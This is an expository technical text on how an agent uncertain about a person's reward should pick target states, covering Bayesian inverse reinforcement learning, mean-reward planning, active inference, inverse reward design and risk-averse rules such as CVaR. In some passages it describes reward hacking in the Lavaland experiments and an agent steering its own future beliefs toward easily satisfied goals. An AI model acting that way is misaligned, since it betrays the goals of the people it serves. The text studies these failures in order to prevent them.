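Cognitive scientists use almost the same calculation to model how people infer one another's goals. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum set out this idea, which they call inverse planning, in papers from 2007 and 2009. On their account, an observer assumes that other people plan sensibly, imagines what someone with each possible goal would do, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the actions. The model of action is usually Boltzmann-rational, with the cost of the best plan in place of Q*, so the more an action adds to the cost of reaching a goal, the less likely someone with that goal is to take it.

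A model of inverse planning succeeds if it matches what observers conclude about a person, even when those observers are mistaken, whereas an IRL method succeeds if it recovers what the person wants. Someone who walks to a cupboard and finds it empty has revealed a belief about its contents as well as a desire. Researchers have extended the models to infer beliefs and emotions, to allow for people who plan only a few steps ahead, and to interpret the actions of teams. Engineers have since used some of this work to build assistants that combine a user's actions with spoken or written instructions to work out what the user is trying to do.

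## The case for pursuing the state with the highest average reward

Once an agent has a posterior over rewards, the simplest rule is to target the state with the highest expected reward. In the three-state example this is A, with a mean of 5.6 against 5 for B. But A could turn out badly, so choosing it needs a defence, and the usual one comes from decision theory.

### Why average at all

Expected-utility theory concerns choices whose outcomes are uncertain. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and the basic rule, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. The main argument for the rule is that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, such as never ranking X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, then the agent acts as if it were maximising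 the expected value of some utility function. Going to A is such a gamble, because the theory treats the agent's ignorance of θ like any other source of chance.

A more familiar argument is based on long-run results. Suppose a service acts for 1,000 people, and their true reward functions vary independently with the same probabilities as the posterior. Sending everyone to A earns 5,600 in total, give or take 200, while sending everyone to B earns exactly 5,000. This argument does not apply to an agent that serves one person 1,000 times. That person has a single θ, so going to A every time earns 10,000, 2,000 or −10,000, and repetition does not average out the error.

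A defender of averaging can also argue that an agent that chooses the state with the best worst case acts on beliefs it doesn't hold. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) cites Abraham Wald's 1950 result that every admissible solution to a worst-case problem also solves the average-case problem for some prior. (A solution is admissible if no other does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under one.) An agent that goes to B because B has the best worst case makes the choice an averaging agent would make if it were certain of θ₃, but its actual posterior gives θ₃ a probability of 0.1.

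### Dewey's value learners

Daniel Dewey applied the rule to agents with unknown goals in 2011. He argued that an advanced agent built to maximise a reward signal would often work against people, because maximising the signal is not the same as meeting human goals. He proposed value learners instead, which start with a distribution over utility functions and update it on what they observe. As the LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* explains, such an agent considers every possible future history of its actions and observations. It picks the action a that maximises

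Σₕ p(h | past, a) Σ_U U(h) p(U | h)

where h is a complete history and U a candidate utility function. The post's example is a drone that can take someone's sandwich to their workplace or to their home. A value learner would score each delivery by the utility functions that would be probable after it, given everything the drone would have seen by then.

This rule is broader than going to the state with the highest mean today. The weights p(U | h) are the ones the agent will have in the future, so a plan can include learning something and then acting on it. In the three-state example, a plan that revealed θ before the agent moved would earn 10 under θ₁, 12 under θ₂ and 5 under θ₃, an average of 10.1. A value learner maximises the average over plans that can react to evidence, so it would prefer this plan to heading straight for A.

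The future weights also create a risk, because an agent that can influence what it will later believe about its goals may steer itself towards goals that are easy to satisfy. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when this problem arises for some types of agent and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. In the example, an agent that could choose what it learns would choose to learn θ₂, because its best available reward would then be 12. Correct Bayesian updating about a fixed θ removes this incentive, because the probability the agent will give θ₂ after any experiment, averaged over the possible results, equals the probability it gives θ₂ now. The problem arises with update rules that lack this property, such as one that takes a person's answer at face value however leading the question was.

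Averaging over whole histories is also difficult because some hypotheses in an agent's belief distribution may predict only the beginning of a history, so it is unclear what utility they should contribute. This problem arises in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), which extends AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, to a wider class of utility functions. One interpretation treats the missing probability as a chance that the agent dies.

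### The mean-reward theorem

Dewey's rule requires far too much computation in general. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a much simpler calculation is enough when the agent will learn nothing more. The agent can replace the unknown reward function with its posterior mean and plan as if that were the true reward function.

To prove this, fix a policy π and let T be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows it. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next, so the list of values satisfies V = R + γTV. Solving for V gives

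V^π(R) = (I − γT)⁻¹R

The inverse exists because γ is less than 1, and it equals the sum I + γT + γ²T² + … . Its entry in row s and column s′ is therefore the discounted number of visits that an agent starting in s can expect to make to s′. Call the whole row w(s, π). The value of the policy from s is then a weighted sum of rewards:

V^π(s; R) = w(s, π) · R

The weights depend on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on the reward. When the agent averages over its posterior, they come outside the expectation:

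E[ V^π(s; R) ] = w(s, π) · E[R]

The right-hand side is the value of π in an ordinary MDP whose reward function is E[R]. Since this holds for every policy, a policy that is optimal in this MDP also has the highest expected value. An MDP always has at least one policy that is optimal from every starting state, so the agent can use the same policy wherever it starts.

If the agent can move straight to any of the three states and collect one reward, then by the theorem it should choose A. The theorem also applies when the states are at different distances. If A were two steps further away than B, with γ = 0.9 and no rewards on the way, A's mean reward would be discounted to 5.6 × 0.81 = 4.5, and the agent should go to B. Planning with the average reward also means that an agent with 100,000 posterior samples has to solve one planning problem instead of 100,000.

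Ramachandran and Amir state the result in terms of loss, the gap between the optimal values and the policy's values under the true reward. Since the optimal values do not depend on the chosen policy, minimising the expected gap from any one state is the same as maximising the expected value there. In the example, the expected losses are 4.5 for A, 5.1 for B and 6.5 for C. They also claim that the same policy is best for every p-norm, a family of ways to combine the gaps from different starting states, but their proof supports this only when the gaps are added up (p = 1).

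A small counterexample with two rooms and two equally likely hypotheses shows why. In the first room, option a has a loss of 0 under the first hypothesis and 0.9 under the second, while option b has losses of 1 and 0. In the second room, a has losses of 0 and 1, and b has losses of 0.9 and 0. The mean-reward policy picks a in the first room and b in the second, so the larger of its two losses is 0.9 under either hypothesis. Picking a in both rooms makes the larger loss 0 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, for an average of 0.5. An agent judged by its worst room should therefore not plan for the mean reward. This distinction between worst-room loss and mean reward disappears for an agent with a single starting state.

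### When more evidence will arrive

The proof assumes a fixed policy that maps states to actions, so it doesn't cover policies that change as the agent learns. O'Donoghue and colleagues give a minimal example where this matters. One action always earns 1. Another earns either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability, so its mean is 0. An agent that maximises the current mean picks the safe action forever and never learns what the other one earns. Trying the unknown action once and then keeping the better of the two earns an expected total of 1.5L − 1.5 over L rounds, which exceeds the safe action's total of L when there are more than three rounds.

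But an agent that learns can sometimes choose greedily without losing anything. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial agents as hypotheses about how people make decisions. One of its tasks has two buttons. The right button gives a reward of 1 with probability s, and the left button gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − s. At the start, every value of s between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

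A reward from the right button is evidence for a high s, and so is a missing reward from the left. Whichever button the agent presses, it gets such evidence with probability s. The distribution of its next belief is therefore the same for both buttons, and so is the reward it can expect from all later rounds. The buttons differ only in their expected reward in the current round. Working backwards from the last round, Ostwald and colleagues prove that pressing the button with the higher posterior mean maximises the total reward, provided the agent never presses the wrong button by accident. For example, after one rewarded press on the right, the mean of s rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the agent should press right again.

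A robot that watches a person from a distance may be in a similar position if the person acts the same way whatever the robot does. But equal information isn't enough to justify heading for A, because the agent may be unable to leave, whereas each round of the button task starts afresh. If θ were going to become known tomorrow whatever the agent did today, heading for A now would earn 5.6 on average, while waiting a day would earn 10.1, minus any reward lost to the delay.

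### When the world depends on the reward

The theorem also assumes that the transition probabilities are the same under every hypothesis. Otherwise the weights w vary with θ, and the mean of weight times reward need not equal the mean weight times the mean reward.

Suppose that under θ₁ the agent has a 15 per cent chance of failing to reach A and getting no reward, while under θ₂ and θ₃ it always reaches A. The average reward from trying to reach A is then 0.6 × 0.85 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 4.7, so the agent should go to B. Multiplying A's mean reward by the average chance of success, 0.91, gives 5.1 and wrongly favours A, because it ignores the fact that the failures occur only under θ₁, when A is most valuable.

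Such a dependence is likely when the person whose reward is unknown shares the agent's surroundings. Someone who hates having a robot on the rug will probably stop it from crossing, so the chance of crossing and the reward for crossing both depend on θ. An agent can handle this by including θ as a hidden part of the state and planning over the combined state, but then it can no longer simply use a single average reward function.

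### When reward is not the same as utility

The best choice in expected-utility theory has the highest expected utility, whereas the target in the theorem has the highest expected reward. These criteria agree only if each extra point of reward adds the same utility. If the person needs at least 4 points for the outcome to be of any use, the sensible target is B, which provides them with certainty, compared with probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.3 for C. Risk-averse decision rules apply a similar nonlinear transformation to utility.

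A defender of the mean can reply that the inferred rewards already measure utility. The likelihood in Bayesian IRL assumes that a person compares actions by their expected total reward, so if the person avoids gambles, the rewards should explain why. This works if the demonstrations include risky choices. If every action had a certain outcome, the demonstrations would contain no direct evidence about how the person evaluates gambles, and the gaps between rewards would depend on the assumed model of the person's mistakes.

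### Whether the hypotheses share a unit

An average over reward functions makes sense only if one unit of reward means the same under every hypothesis. Boutilier (2003) calls the quantity being maximised "expected expected utility", because it averages over utility functions as well as outcomes, and objects that the resulting decisions depend on how each utility function is represented. Doubling every number in one utility function changes the average, even though that function on its own would still lead to the same choices.

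Multiplying all the rewards under θ₂ in the example by a factor k makes the means 5 + 0.6k for A, 3.5 + 1.5k for B and 3.6k for C. At k = 1 the agent goes to A. At k = 5/3 the three states tie at 6, and above that the agent goes to C. Someone whose true reward function is θ₂ would make the same choices with the original rewards as with the scaled ones.

The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about societies that makes the difficulty precise. If each member's preferences obey expected-utility theory, society's preferences do too, and society's preferences never contradict a unanimous ranking, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. With hypotheses in place of members, this is a good argument for taking some kind of average. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and each weight combines a hypothesis's probability with the size of its unit. Each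 of the states A, B and C is the best target under some set of weights.

The usual reply is that the inference has already fixed the units. Under the Boltzmann model, the odds that a person picks one option over another are exp(β × difference in value). If someone picks the better of two options 73 per cent of the time, β times the difference must be about 1, so the options differ by 2 points at β = 0.5 and by 10 points at β = 0.1. Using the same β for every hypothesis therefore gives a one-point difference the same effect on the person's choices under each. The prior also constrains the units, since Ramachandran and Amir give rewards the same bound or spread under every hypothesis. An error in the common unit multiplies every mean by the same factor, so the best policy stays the same.

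This reply fixes the units by assumption. People who care little but choose carefully can behave the same way as people who care a lot but choose carelessly, and θ₁ and θ₂ may not describe equally careful people. Some methods also discard information about the scale of the rewards. For example, Šošić and colleagues' rescaled likelihood gives the best action the same advantage in every state, however much is at stake, so only the prior determines the inferred size of the rewards.

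Another way to set the units is to rescale each hypothesis so that its worst state scores 0 and its best scores 1. In the example, A still has the highest average, at 0.60 against 0.49 for B and 0.37 for C. But the units now depend on which states are on the list. Suppose we add a state D worth −90 under θ₁, 2 under θ₂ and −10 under θ₃. D is never better than A, but it increases the range under θ₁ from 10 to 100 points, which shrinks the rescaled differences between A, B and C under that hypothesis. The averages become 0.60 for A, 0.76 for B and 0.91 for C, so adding D changes the target from A to C.

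### Steering towards a target distribution

Active inference, a framework from neuroscience, describes goals as a probability distribution over states instead of a reward function. The agent has a target distribution C, which gives high probability to the states it prefers, and it picks actions that bring the states it expects to visit into line with C. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, connect the two descriptions by setting

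C(s) = exp(βR(s)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(βR(s)) over all states. Here β sets how strongly the agent prefers states with more reward, and is not an estimate of anyone's reliability.

If Q(s) is the probability that a plan ends in state s, and the agent can observe its state, the plan's expected free energy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and C, a measure of mismatch that is zero when they are equal. Substituting the formula for C gives

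G = Σ Q(s) log( Q(s) / C(s) ) = −β E_Q[R] − H(Q) + log Z

where E_Q[R] is the plan's expected reward and H(Q) is its entropy, a measure of how spread out the possible end states are. The agent minimises G, so it likes expected reward but also likes unpredictability. Suppose it could go to A, for a mean reward of 5.6, or enter a lottery that sends it to A or B with equal chances, for a mean of 5.3. The lottery's entropy is log 2, about 0.69, so at β = 1 the agent prefers the lottery. Above β = 2.3 it prefers A.

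Da Costa and colleagues prove that as β grows without limit, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward, and entropy only breaks ties. But standard active inference is guaranteed to be optimal only when planning one step ahead. It scores a first action by summing over all the sequences that begin with that action, including continuations the agent would later reject. A recursive version, which assumes that the agent will also choose well at later steps, is optimal over any finite number of steps.

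These proofs assume that the agent knows R. When it doesn't, it can also build C from behaviour. In *Bayesian Policy Selection Using Active Inference* (Çatal, Nauta and colleagues, 2019), the task is to drive an underpowered car up a hill. The researchers drove it up five times to show which states were preferable at each moment. The resulting distribution was broad at the start and narrow at the summit, and a policy trained on it reached the top from any starting position. This method avoids inferring a reward, but the distribution records where the drivers went without distinguishing states they wanted to be in from states they only had to pass through.

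### Three ways to average the target

If the agent has a posterior over R, each hypothesis θ gives its own target distribution, and the agent has to combine them. It can average the rewards and then take the exponential, average the normalized distributions, or average the exponentials and then normalize. The result depends on which order it uses, and the table shows the probabilities each one gives in the three-state example at β = 1.

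| What the agent averages | A | B | C | As β grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rewards | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.08 | All on A |
| The normalised distributions | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Each state's probability of being best |
| The unnormalised exponentials | 0.21 | 0.002 | 0.79 | All on C |

Averaging the rewards agrees with the mean-reward theorem and follows from the definition of expected free energy, G. If the agent averages G over its posterior, the rewards affect the choice of plan only through −β E_Q[E[R]], because the average of log Z is the same for every plan. Minimising the averaged G is equivalent to steering towards a target proportional to exp(βE[R]).

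The formula then no longer depends on the agent's uncertainty about θ. O'Donoghue and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in the reinforcement-learning methods that use the formula. Suppose their problem with one unknown action has 99 other actions that each earn about 1. At β = 1, an agent that picks actions with the formula's probabilities tries the unknown one about once in 270 rounds, and less often at higher β.

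Averaging the normalised distributions answers a different question. Under any one hypothesis,

C(s) = 1 / Σ exp( β(R(s′) − R(s)) )

where the sum runs over all states s′, including s itself. If s is the best state, every term except its own vanishes as β grows, and C(s) tends to 1. If some other state is better, that state's term explodes and C(s) tends to 0. The average over the posterior is therefore the probability that s is best, which is 0.6 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.3 for C. Picking a target at random with these probabilities is Thompson sampling, a method for exploring.

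These probabilities do not depend on the units of each hypothesis, so Boutilier's objection does not apply to them. But they do not reflect how much better or worse one state is than another. If A were worth −1,000 under θ₃ instead of −10, its mean would fall from 5.6 to −93.4, but it would still have a 0.6 chance of being the best state.

Averaging the unnormalised exponentials favours states with uncertain rewards. At β = 1 the averages are about 13,200 for A, 148 for B and 48,800 for C. Their logarithms, 9.5, 5 and 10.8, are the scores that the states receive in units of reward. C scores almost as high as its best case of 12, although its mean is 3.6. For a Gaussian reward the score is the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so a larger variance always raises it. When β is below about 0.34, the bonus for uncertainty is small enough that A scores highest.

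K-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend, uses this kind of average on purpose. Its bonus makes the agent try actions it knows little about, and shrinks as the agent tries them more. In their problem with one unknown action, K-learning falls short of perfect play by at most 2.2 points in total, compared with 1.5 for the best possible strategy. The method that averages rewards first performs worse as the number of alternatives grows. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) later derived K-learning as an approximation to the probability of being best.

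The bonus helps because the agent sees the rewards it receives and can change course. An agent that commits to one target cannot, and C would give it no reward under either θ₁ or θ₃. The unnormalised average is also the least robust of the three when the units are uncertain, because even the zero point matters. Adding 10 to every reward under θ₃ preserves the ranking of the states and the gaps between them under that hypothesis, but at β = 1 it moves the target from C to B.

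## The case for avoiding states whose reward is uncertain

The state with the highest average reward may also have the worst possible outcome. This is true of A in the three-state example, and B would have the higher average if just over three percentage points of probability moved from θ₁ to θ₃. A cautious agent gives up some average reward to avoid the worst outcomes. The argument for caution is strongest where the agent's probabilities are least reliable, often in situations its designer never considered.

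### What an average can hide

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated robot whose direct route to a goal crosses a grassy area that is probably easy to drive through but might hide mud or holes. Crossing it adds 50 points with probability 0.4, 40 points with probability 0.3 and nothing with probability 0.2, but subtracts 40 points with probability 0.05 and 500 points with probability 0.05. The average is a gain of 5 points, so an agent that plans for the average drives straight across, despite a one-in-twenty chance of losing 500.

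If a designer overlooks a danger, the agent gets no evidence about it, and its posterior for that part of the reward is the same as its prior. Suppose the designer never thought about lava, and the prior makes a reward of +10 for each lava cell as likely as −10, so the mean is 0. If grass has a reward of −0.2, an agent that plans with the mean alone would rather walk on lava than on grass. The zero comes from the symmetry of the prior, but the agent treats it the same as a zero based on a thousand observations.

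### The written reward as evidence

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is too complex for designers to write down exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy instead. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) developed a method for working out how far an agent can trust such a proxy. They assume that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the training environment. The written reward is therefore good evidence about what the designer wants in that environment, but not about anything the environment didn't contain.

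Let θ be the intended feature weights and θ̃ the weights the designer wrote. The designer expects the robot to be roughly optimal for θ̃, following each path with a probability proportional to the exponential of its written reward. Let f(θ̃) be the feature totals that such a robot would collect on average in the training environment, such as the number of steps on grass. The likelihood of the written reward is then

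p(θ̃ | θ) = exp( β θᵀf(θ̃) ) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = ∫ exp( β θᵀf(v) ) dv

and the integral runs over every set of weights v that the designer could have written. As in the Boltzmann model, β sets how reliable the designer is.

In an invented example, the training environment has a dirt path and a grass path with two grass cells, and the designer can write a reward that leads to either one. Three hypotheses about the intended reward are equally likely: (1) grass costs 1 point per cell and lava is harmless, (2) grass costs 1 point per cell and lava costs 10, or (3) grass earns 1 point per cell and lava is harmless. The designer writes a reward that leads to the dirt path. With β = 1, the probability of this choice is 0.88 under the first two hypotheses and 0.12 under the third, so the posterior is 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The agent has learned to avoid grass, but it still can't tell the first two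 hypotheses apart because neither path crosses lava.

Z(θ) is the difficult part of the calculation, because the agent needs its value for each θ it considers, and every point in the integral requires a plan for a different written reward. In the first of their two approximations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a finite sample of written rewards, plan for each, and add up the results. They found that including the candidate θ itself in the sample helped.

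The second approximation integrates over paths through the training environment instead:

Z(θ) ≈ ( ∫ exp( θᵀφ(ξ) ) dξ )^β

where φ(ξ) is the list of feature totals along the path ξ. This turns the problem into ordinary IRL. The agent works out how a robot would behave under the written reward, pretends that it has seen β demonstrations with those average feature totals, and infers the reward from them. The more it trusts the designer, the more demonstrations it pretends to have seen.

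### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world with four types of terrain: target, dirt, grass and lava. The robot should reach the target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid the lava. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. The researchers compared how often a robot entered lava cells when it took the written reward literally and when it inferred a posterior over reward functions, drew samples from it, and planned for the worst of them.

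One version tested for side effects, the harm an agent does because its reward function leaves something out. The robot could recognise lava, but the training map had none, so the weight on lava in the written reward was arbitrary. The literal robot sometimes drove through the lava, while the cautious robot went round it because its samples included reward functions that penalised lava heavily.

Another version tested for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the written reward. The robot had two sensors, each with three features that identified the terrain, and the sensors always agreed in training. In the test, lava registered as grass on the first sensor and as the target on the second, so a robot that relied on the second could head for the lava. Reward functions based on either sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the posterior gave weight to both.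 The cautious robot went to a cell that both sensors identified as the target.

In the last two versions, the robot had no feature for lava. It observed 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a Gaussian distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to give the target a reward of 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2, and forgot about lava. When the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains, the cautious robot still avoided lava, because reward functions that implicitly penalised it were as likely as the designer's. When the designer used a classifier and attached rewards to its outputs, every method did much worse. The classifier had to label each lava cell as a familiar terrain, and had a good chance of labelling at least one as the target.

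These results support combining inference with caution, but they don't show how much each contributed, because the experiment did not include a robot that inferred the posterior and then planned for its mean. All the unfamiliar terrain in the tests was dangerous, so avoiding it was always the right decision.

### Three cautious rules

The worst-case rule scores a state by its lowest reward under any hypothesis, or under any sampled hypothesis if the agent works with samples. A second rule uses the mean reward minus k standard deviations, where k sets the penalty for spread. The third uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 10 per cent. The table applies the rules to the three-state example.

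| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.6 | 5 | 3.6 |
| Worst case | −10 | 5 | 0 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −0.7 | 5 | −1.9 |
| Average of the worst 10 per cent | −10 | 5 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 50 per cent | 1.2 | 5 | 0 |

All the cautious rules select B, and very little caution is needed. B ranks above A once k exceeds about 0.1, or once the agent excludes the best 12 per cent of outcomes from the average.

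The worst-case score does not take probabilities into account. If θ₃ had a probability of one in a million, A would still score −10. The score also depends on how many samples the agent draws. For a Gaussian reward, the lowest sample is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean with 10 samples, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. An agent with more computing power therefore becomes more cautious for no good reason. CVaR converges to a fixed value as the number of samples grows.

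Penalizing the standard deviation also penalizes the chance of an unusually high reward. Suppose a state E is worth 5 under θ₁ and θ₂ and 25 under θ₃, with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 6. E is never worse than B and might be much better, but the agent prefers B for any k above 1/3. Under CVaR, a state that is at least as good as another under every hypothesis never ranks below it.

A related measure, value at risk, is the highest reward that the agent can count on with a given probability. At a probability of 0.9, the value at risk of A is 2, and it would still be 2 if the reward under θ₃ were −1,000. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, prefer CVaR partly for this reason and partly because finding the policy with the best value at risk is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. CVaR has a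 convenient formula that also works for a discrete posterior:

CVaR = max_σ ( σ − E[ max(0, σ − X) ] / q )

where X is the reward and q is the fraction of outcomes to average. For A with q = 0.5, the best σ is 10. The expected shortfall below 10 is 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 20 = 4.4, so the CVaR is 10 − 4.4/0.5 = 1.2, as in the table.

CVaR can also be read as a way of allowing for error in the posterior. It equals the lowest mean obtainable by changing the probabilities of the hypotheses, if no probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q. With q = 0.1, the probability of θ₃ can rise from 0.1 to 1, which gives A its score of −10. This partly answers the objection from Wald's theorem that a worst-case agent acts on beliefs it doesn't hold, because an agent that uses CVaR can keep its posterior as its best estimate and still allow for a limited error in it.

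An agent planning a path through several states can take the worst case once for the whole path or separately at each step. Suppose one cell is worth 3 under one hypothesis and −3 under another, and a second cell is worth the reverse. A path through both is worth 0 under either hypothesis, but taking the minimum at each step gives −6. The per-step minimum ignores correlations between states and is never less cautious than the whole-path minimum. Nevertheless, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found it considerably more robust in Lavaland. It needed only one sample that gave a low reward to each type of terrain, and this could be a different sample for each type, whereas the whole-path minimum needed a single sample that gave every type a low reward.

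### Worse than what?

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change behaviour in a task of fixed length, because every course of action gains the same total. Observed behaviour therefore can't reveal the constant, which could differ between hypotheses. The constant doesn't affect the choices of an agent that maximises the mean, since adding it under one hypothesis raises the mean of every state equally, but it can completely change what a cautious agent does.

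If we subtract 20 from every reward under θ₁, the worst cases become −10 for A, −15 for B and −20 for C, so the worst-case rule selects A. B, previously the only state with a certain reward, now has a reward of −15 under θ₁ and 5 under the other two hypotheses.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the agent should measure each option's reward relative to a reference point, which is some standard alternative. The choice of reference matters a great deal. The next table gives the worst case for each state after subtracting the reward of the reference under each hypothesis.

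| Reference | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rewards as given) | −10 | 5 | 0 | B |
| State A | 0 | −5 | −10 | A |
| State B | −15 | 0 | −5 | B |
| State C | −10 | −7 | 0 | C |
| Best state under each hypothesis | −15 | −7 | −10 | B |

When one of the three states is the reference, a worst-case agent always chooses it, so it is effectively the agent's default. The reference scores 0 under every hypothesis, and the agent would choose another state only if that state were better under every hypothesis, which neither of the other two is. The last row instead uses the best available state under each hypothesis as the reference, so the scores measure regret, the reward the agent misses by not choosing that state. This treats no single state as the default, but like the rescaling of rewards discussed earlier, it depends on which states are on the list.

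In Lavaland the researchers tried three references. The first was the robot's initial state, which makes the robot tend to stay put when it is very unsure. The second was the average feature totals from training, which makes it fall back on behaviour like that in the training environment. The third was the logarithm of the sum of exponentiated rewards over all paths, a soft version of the best path's reward. In the three-state example, the equivalent quantity is within 0.01 of the best state's reward under every hypothesis. The training totals worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training map that the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right reference to depend on the situation.

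Brown and colleagues' method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), can score a policy by its own total reward or by how much that reward exceeds the demonstrator's. In one experiment, a single demonstration crossed only white cells on its way to an exit, and the agent had to plan from a part of the grid where red cells blocked the shortest route. When BROIL considered only the policy's own total reward over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, it took a short cut through a red cell, because some hypotheses also penalised white cells and a longer path would cross more of them. When BROIL scored the policy relative to the demonstrator, with the same posterior and degree of caution, it avoided red cells completely.

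### How much caution to use

BROIL doesn't have to choose between the mean and the tail. It maximises

λ × mean + (1 − λ) × CVaR

where λ = 1 ignores risk and λ = 0 considers only the worst outcomes. In the three-state example, with CVaR over the worst 10 per cent, an agent would choose B until λ exceeded 0.96. In a small known MDP, the problem is a linear programme.

Brown and colleagues tried this on a factory machine that passes through four stages of ageing. At each stage, the operator can replace parts at a fairly predictable cost or do nothing, which is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive, especially for an old machine. They sampled 2,000 reward functions and used CVaR over the worst 1 per cent. The policy for λ = 1 never replaced parts, while the policy for λ = 0 sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages and always in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ greatly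 improved the worst outcomes while only slightly lowering the average reward.

Javed and colleagues extended BROIL to continuous environments with unknown dynamics by training a policy step by step. In their test with a grassy area whose reward was uncertain, the robot drove straight through the grass at high λ, partly avoided it at λ = 0.45, and took a longer path to avoid it almost entirely at low λ. But training was unstable at λ = 0, where only the tail is considered, and the resulting policy was worse than the one for λ = 0.2 on both the mean and the CVaR.

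In other tests, caution improved the outcome the designer cared about. A simulated robot had to learn from three comparisons that it should pick up litter and stay out of a grey border. The version that planned for the mean reward picked up 1.6 pieces per episode, whereas the cautious version picked up 8.4 and spent less time in the border. The comparisons had left it unclear whether being in the white central area was good in itself. Under the mean reward, being there was worth about as much as picking up litter, so the first robot had little reason to pick any up. Many hypotheses gave the white area a negative value, so the cautious robot favoured behaviour that was good under all of them. However, Javed and colleagues reported results for the best value of λ, so someone who had to choose it in advance might do less well.

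Bajgar and colleagues ran a broader comparison on their 100 random grids. For each of the ValueWalk, QVIRL and AVRIL posteriors, they planned one policy for the mean and another for the worst 10 per cent. True reward is again scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100. The last two columns show each policy's scores over ValueWalk's posterior, which can exceed 100.

| Policy | True reward | Posterior average | Worst 10 per cent of posterior |
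|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

With the two good posteriors, caution improved the worst 10 per cent by only 2.2 and 0.7 points, less than the standard errors of the scores, and lowered the posterior average by 4.4 and 16.8 points. It helped far more with AVRIL's overconfident posterior, where it turned a policy worse than random into a mediocre one, but using a better posterior helped even more. The last row shows that the cautious criterion can undervalue a good policy. The policy that was actually best scored −4.1 on it, because the demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells and that policy was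 not chosen to avoid the rest.

### Paralysis

An agent that avoids everything uncertain will also miss good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. In a world full of unfamiliar things, such an agent might do almost nothing.

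Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, observed something like this on 12-by-12 grids. His agents planned cautiously while they learned the reward by asking questions about batches of environments. Early on, they stayed close to where they started and earned much less than agents that planned for the mean reward. The gap closed only when the reward was almost certain and the mean-reward agents were also nearly optimal. In a test where each batch introduced new features, caution roughly halved the variance of the total reward while the agent was very unsure.

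Liampas compared using the worst case at each step, over 10 or 100 samples, with using the mean minus a multiple of the variance. A multiple of one gave the best balance of reward and risk. However, variance is in squared units, so multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the penalty by a hundred. In the three-state example, the mean minus the variance is −34.2 for A and −26.6 for C. If B were unavailable, the agent would prefer a state certain to be worth −20 to either of them, even though A is never worth less than −10. Liampas warns that, at this extreme, an agent chooses a harmful action because the result is certain.

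Defenders of caution can reply that an agent should be more cautious when the stakes are higher. Brown and colleagues argue that a car should slow down or change lanes when it encounters an unknown object in the road, whereas a robot vacuum cleaner can carry on over an unfamiliar floor pattern. It also helps to choose a good reference point. If the default is the behaviour that worked in training, a very uncertain agent continues with that instead of stopping. This works only while the familiar behaviour remains available and safe.

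### Dependence on the prior

Every rule for choosing target states depends on the prior where evidence is lacking. A cautious rule depends especially on how much probability the prior gives to extreme rewards, which is hard to judge for a danger nobody has thought of.

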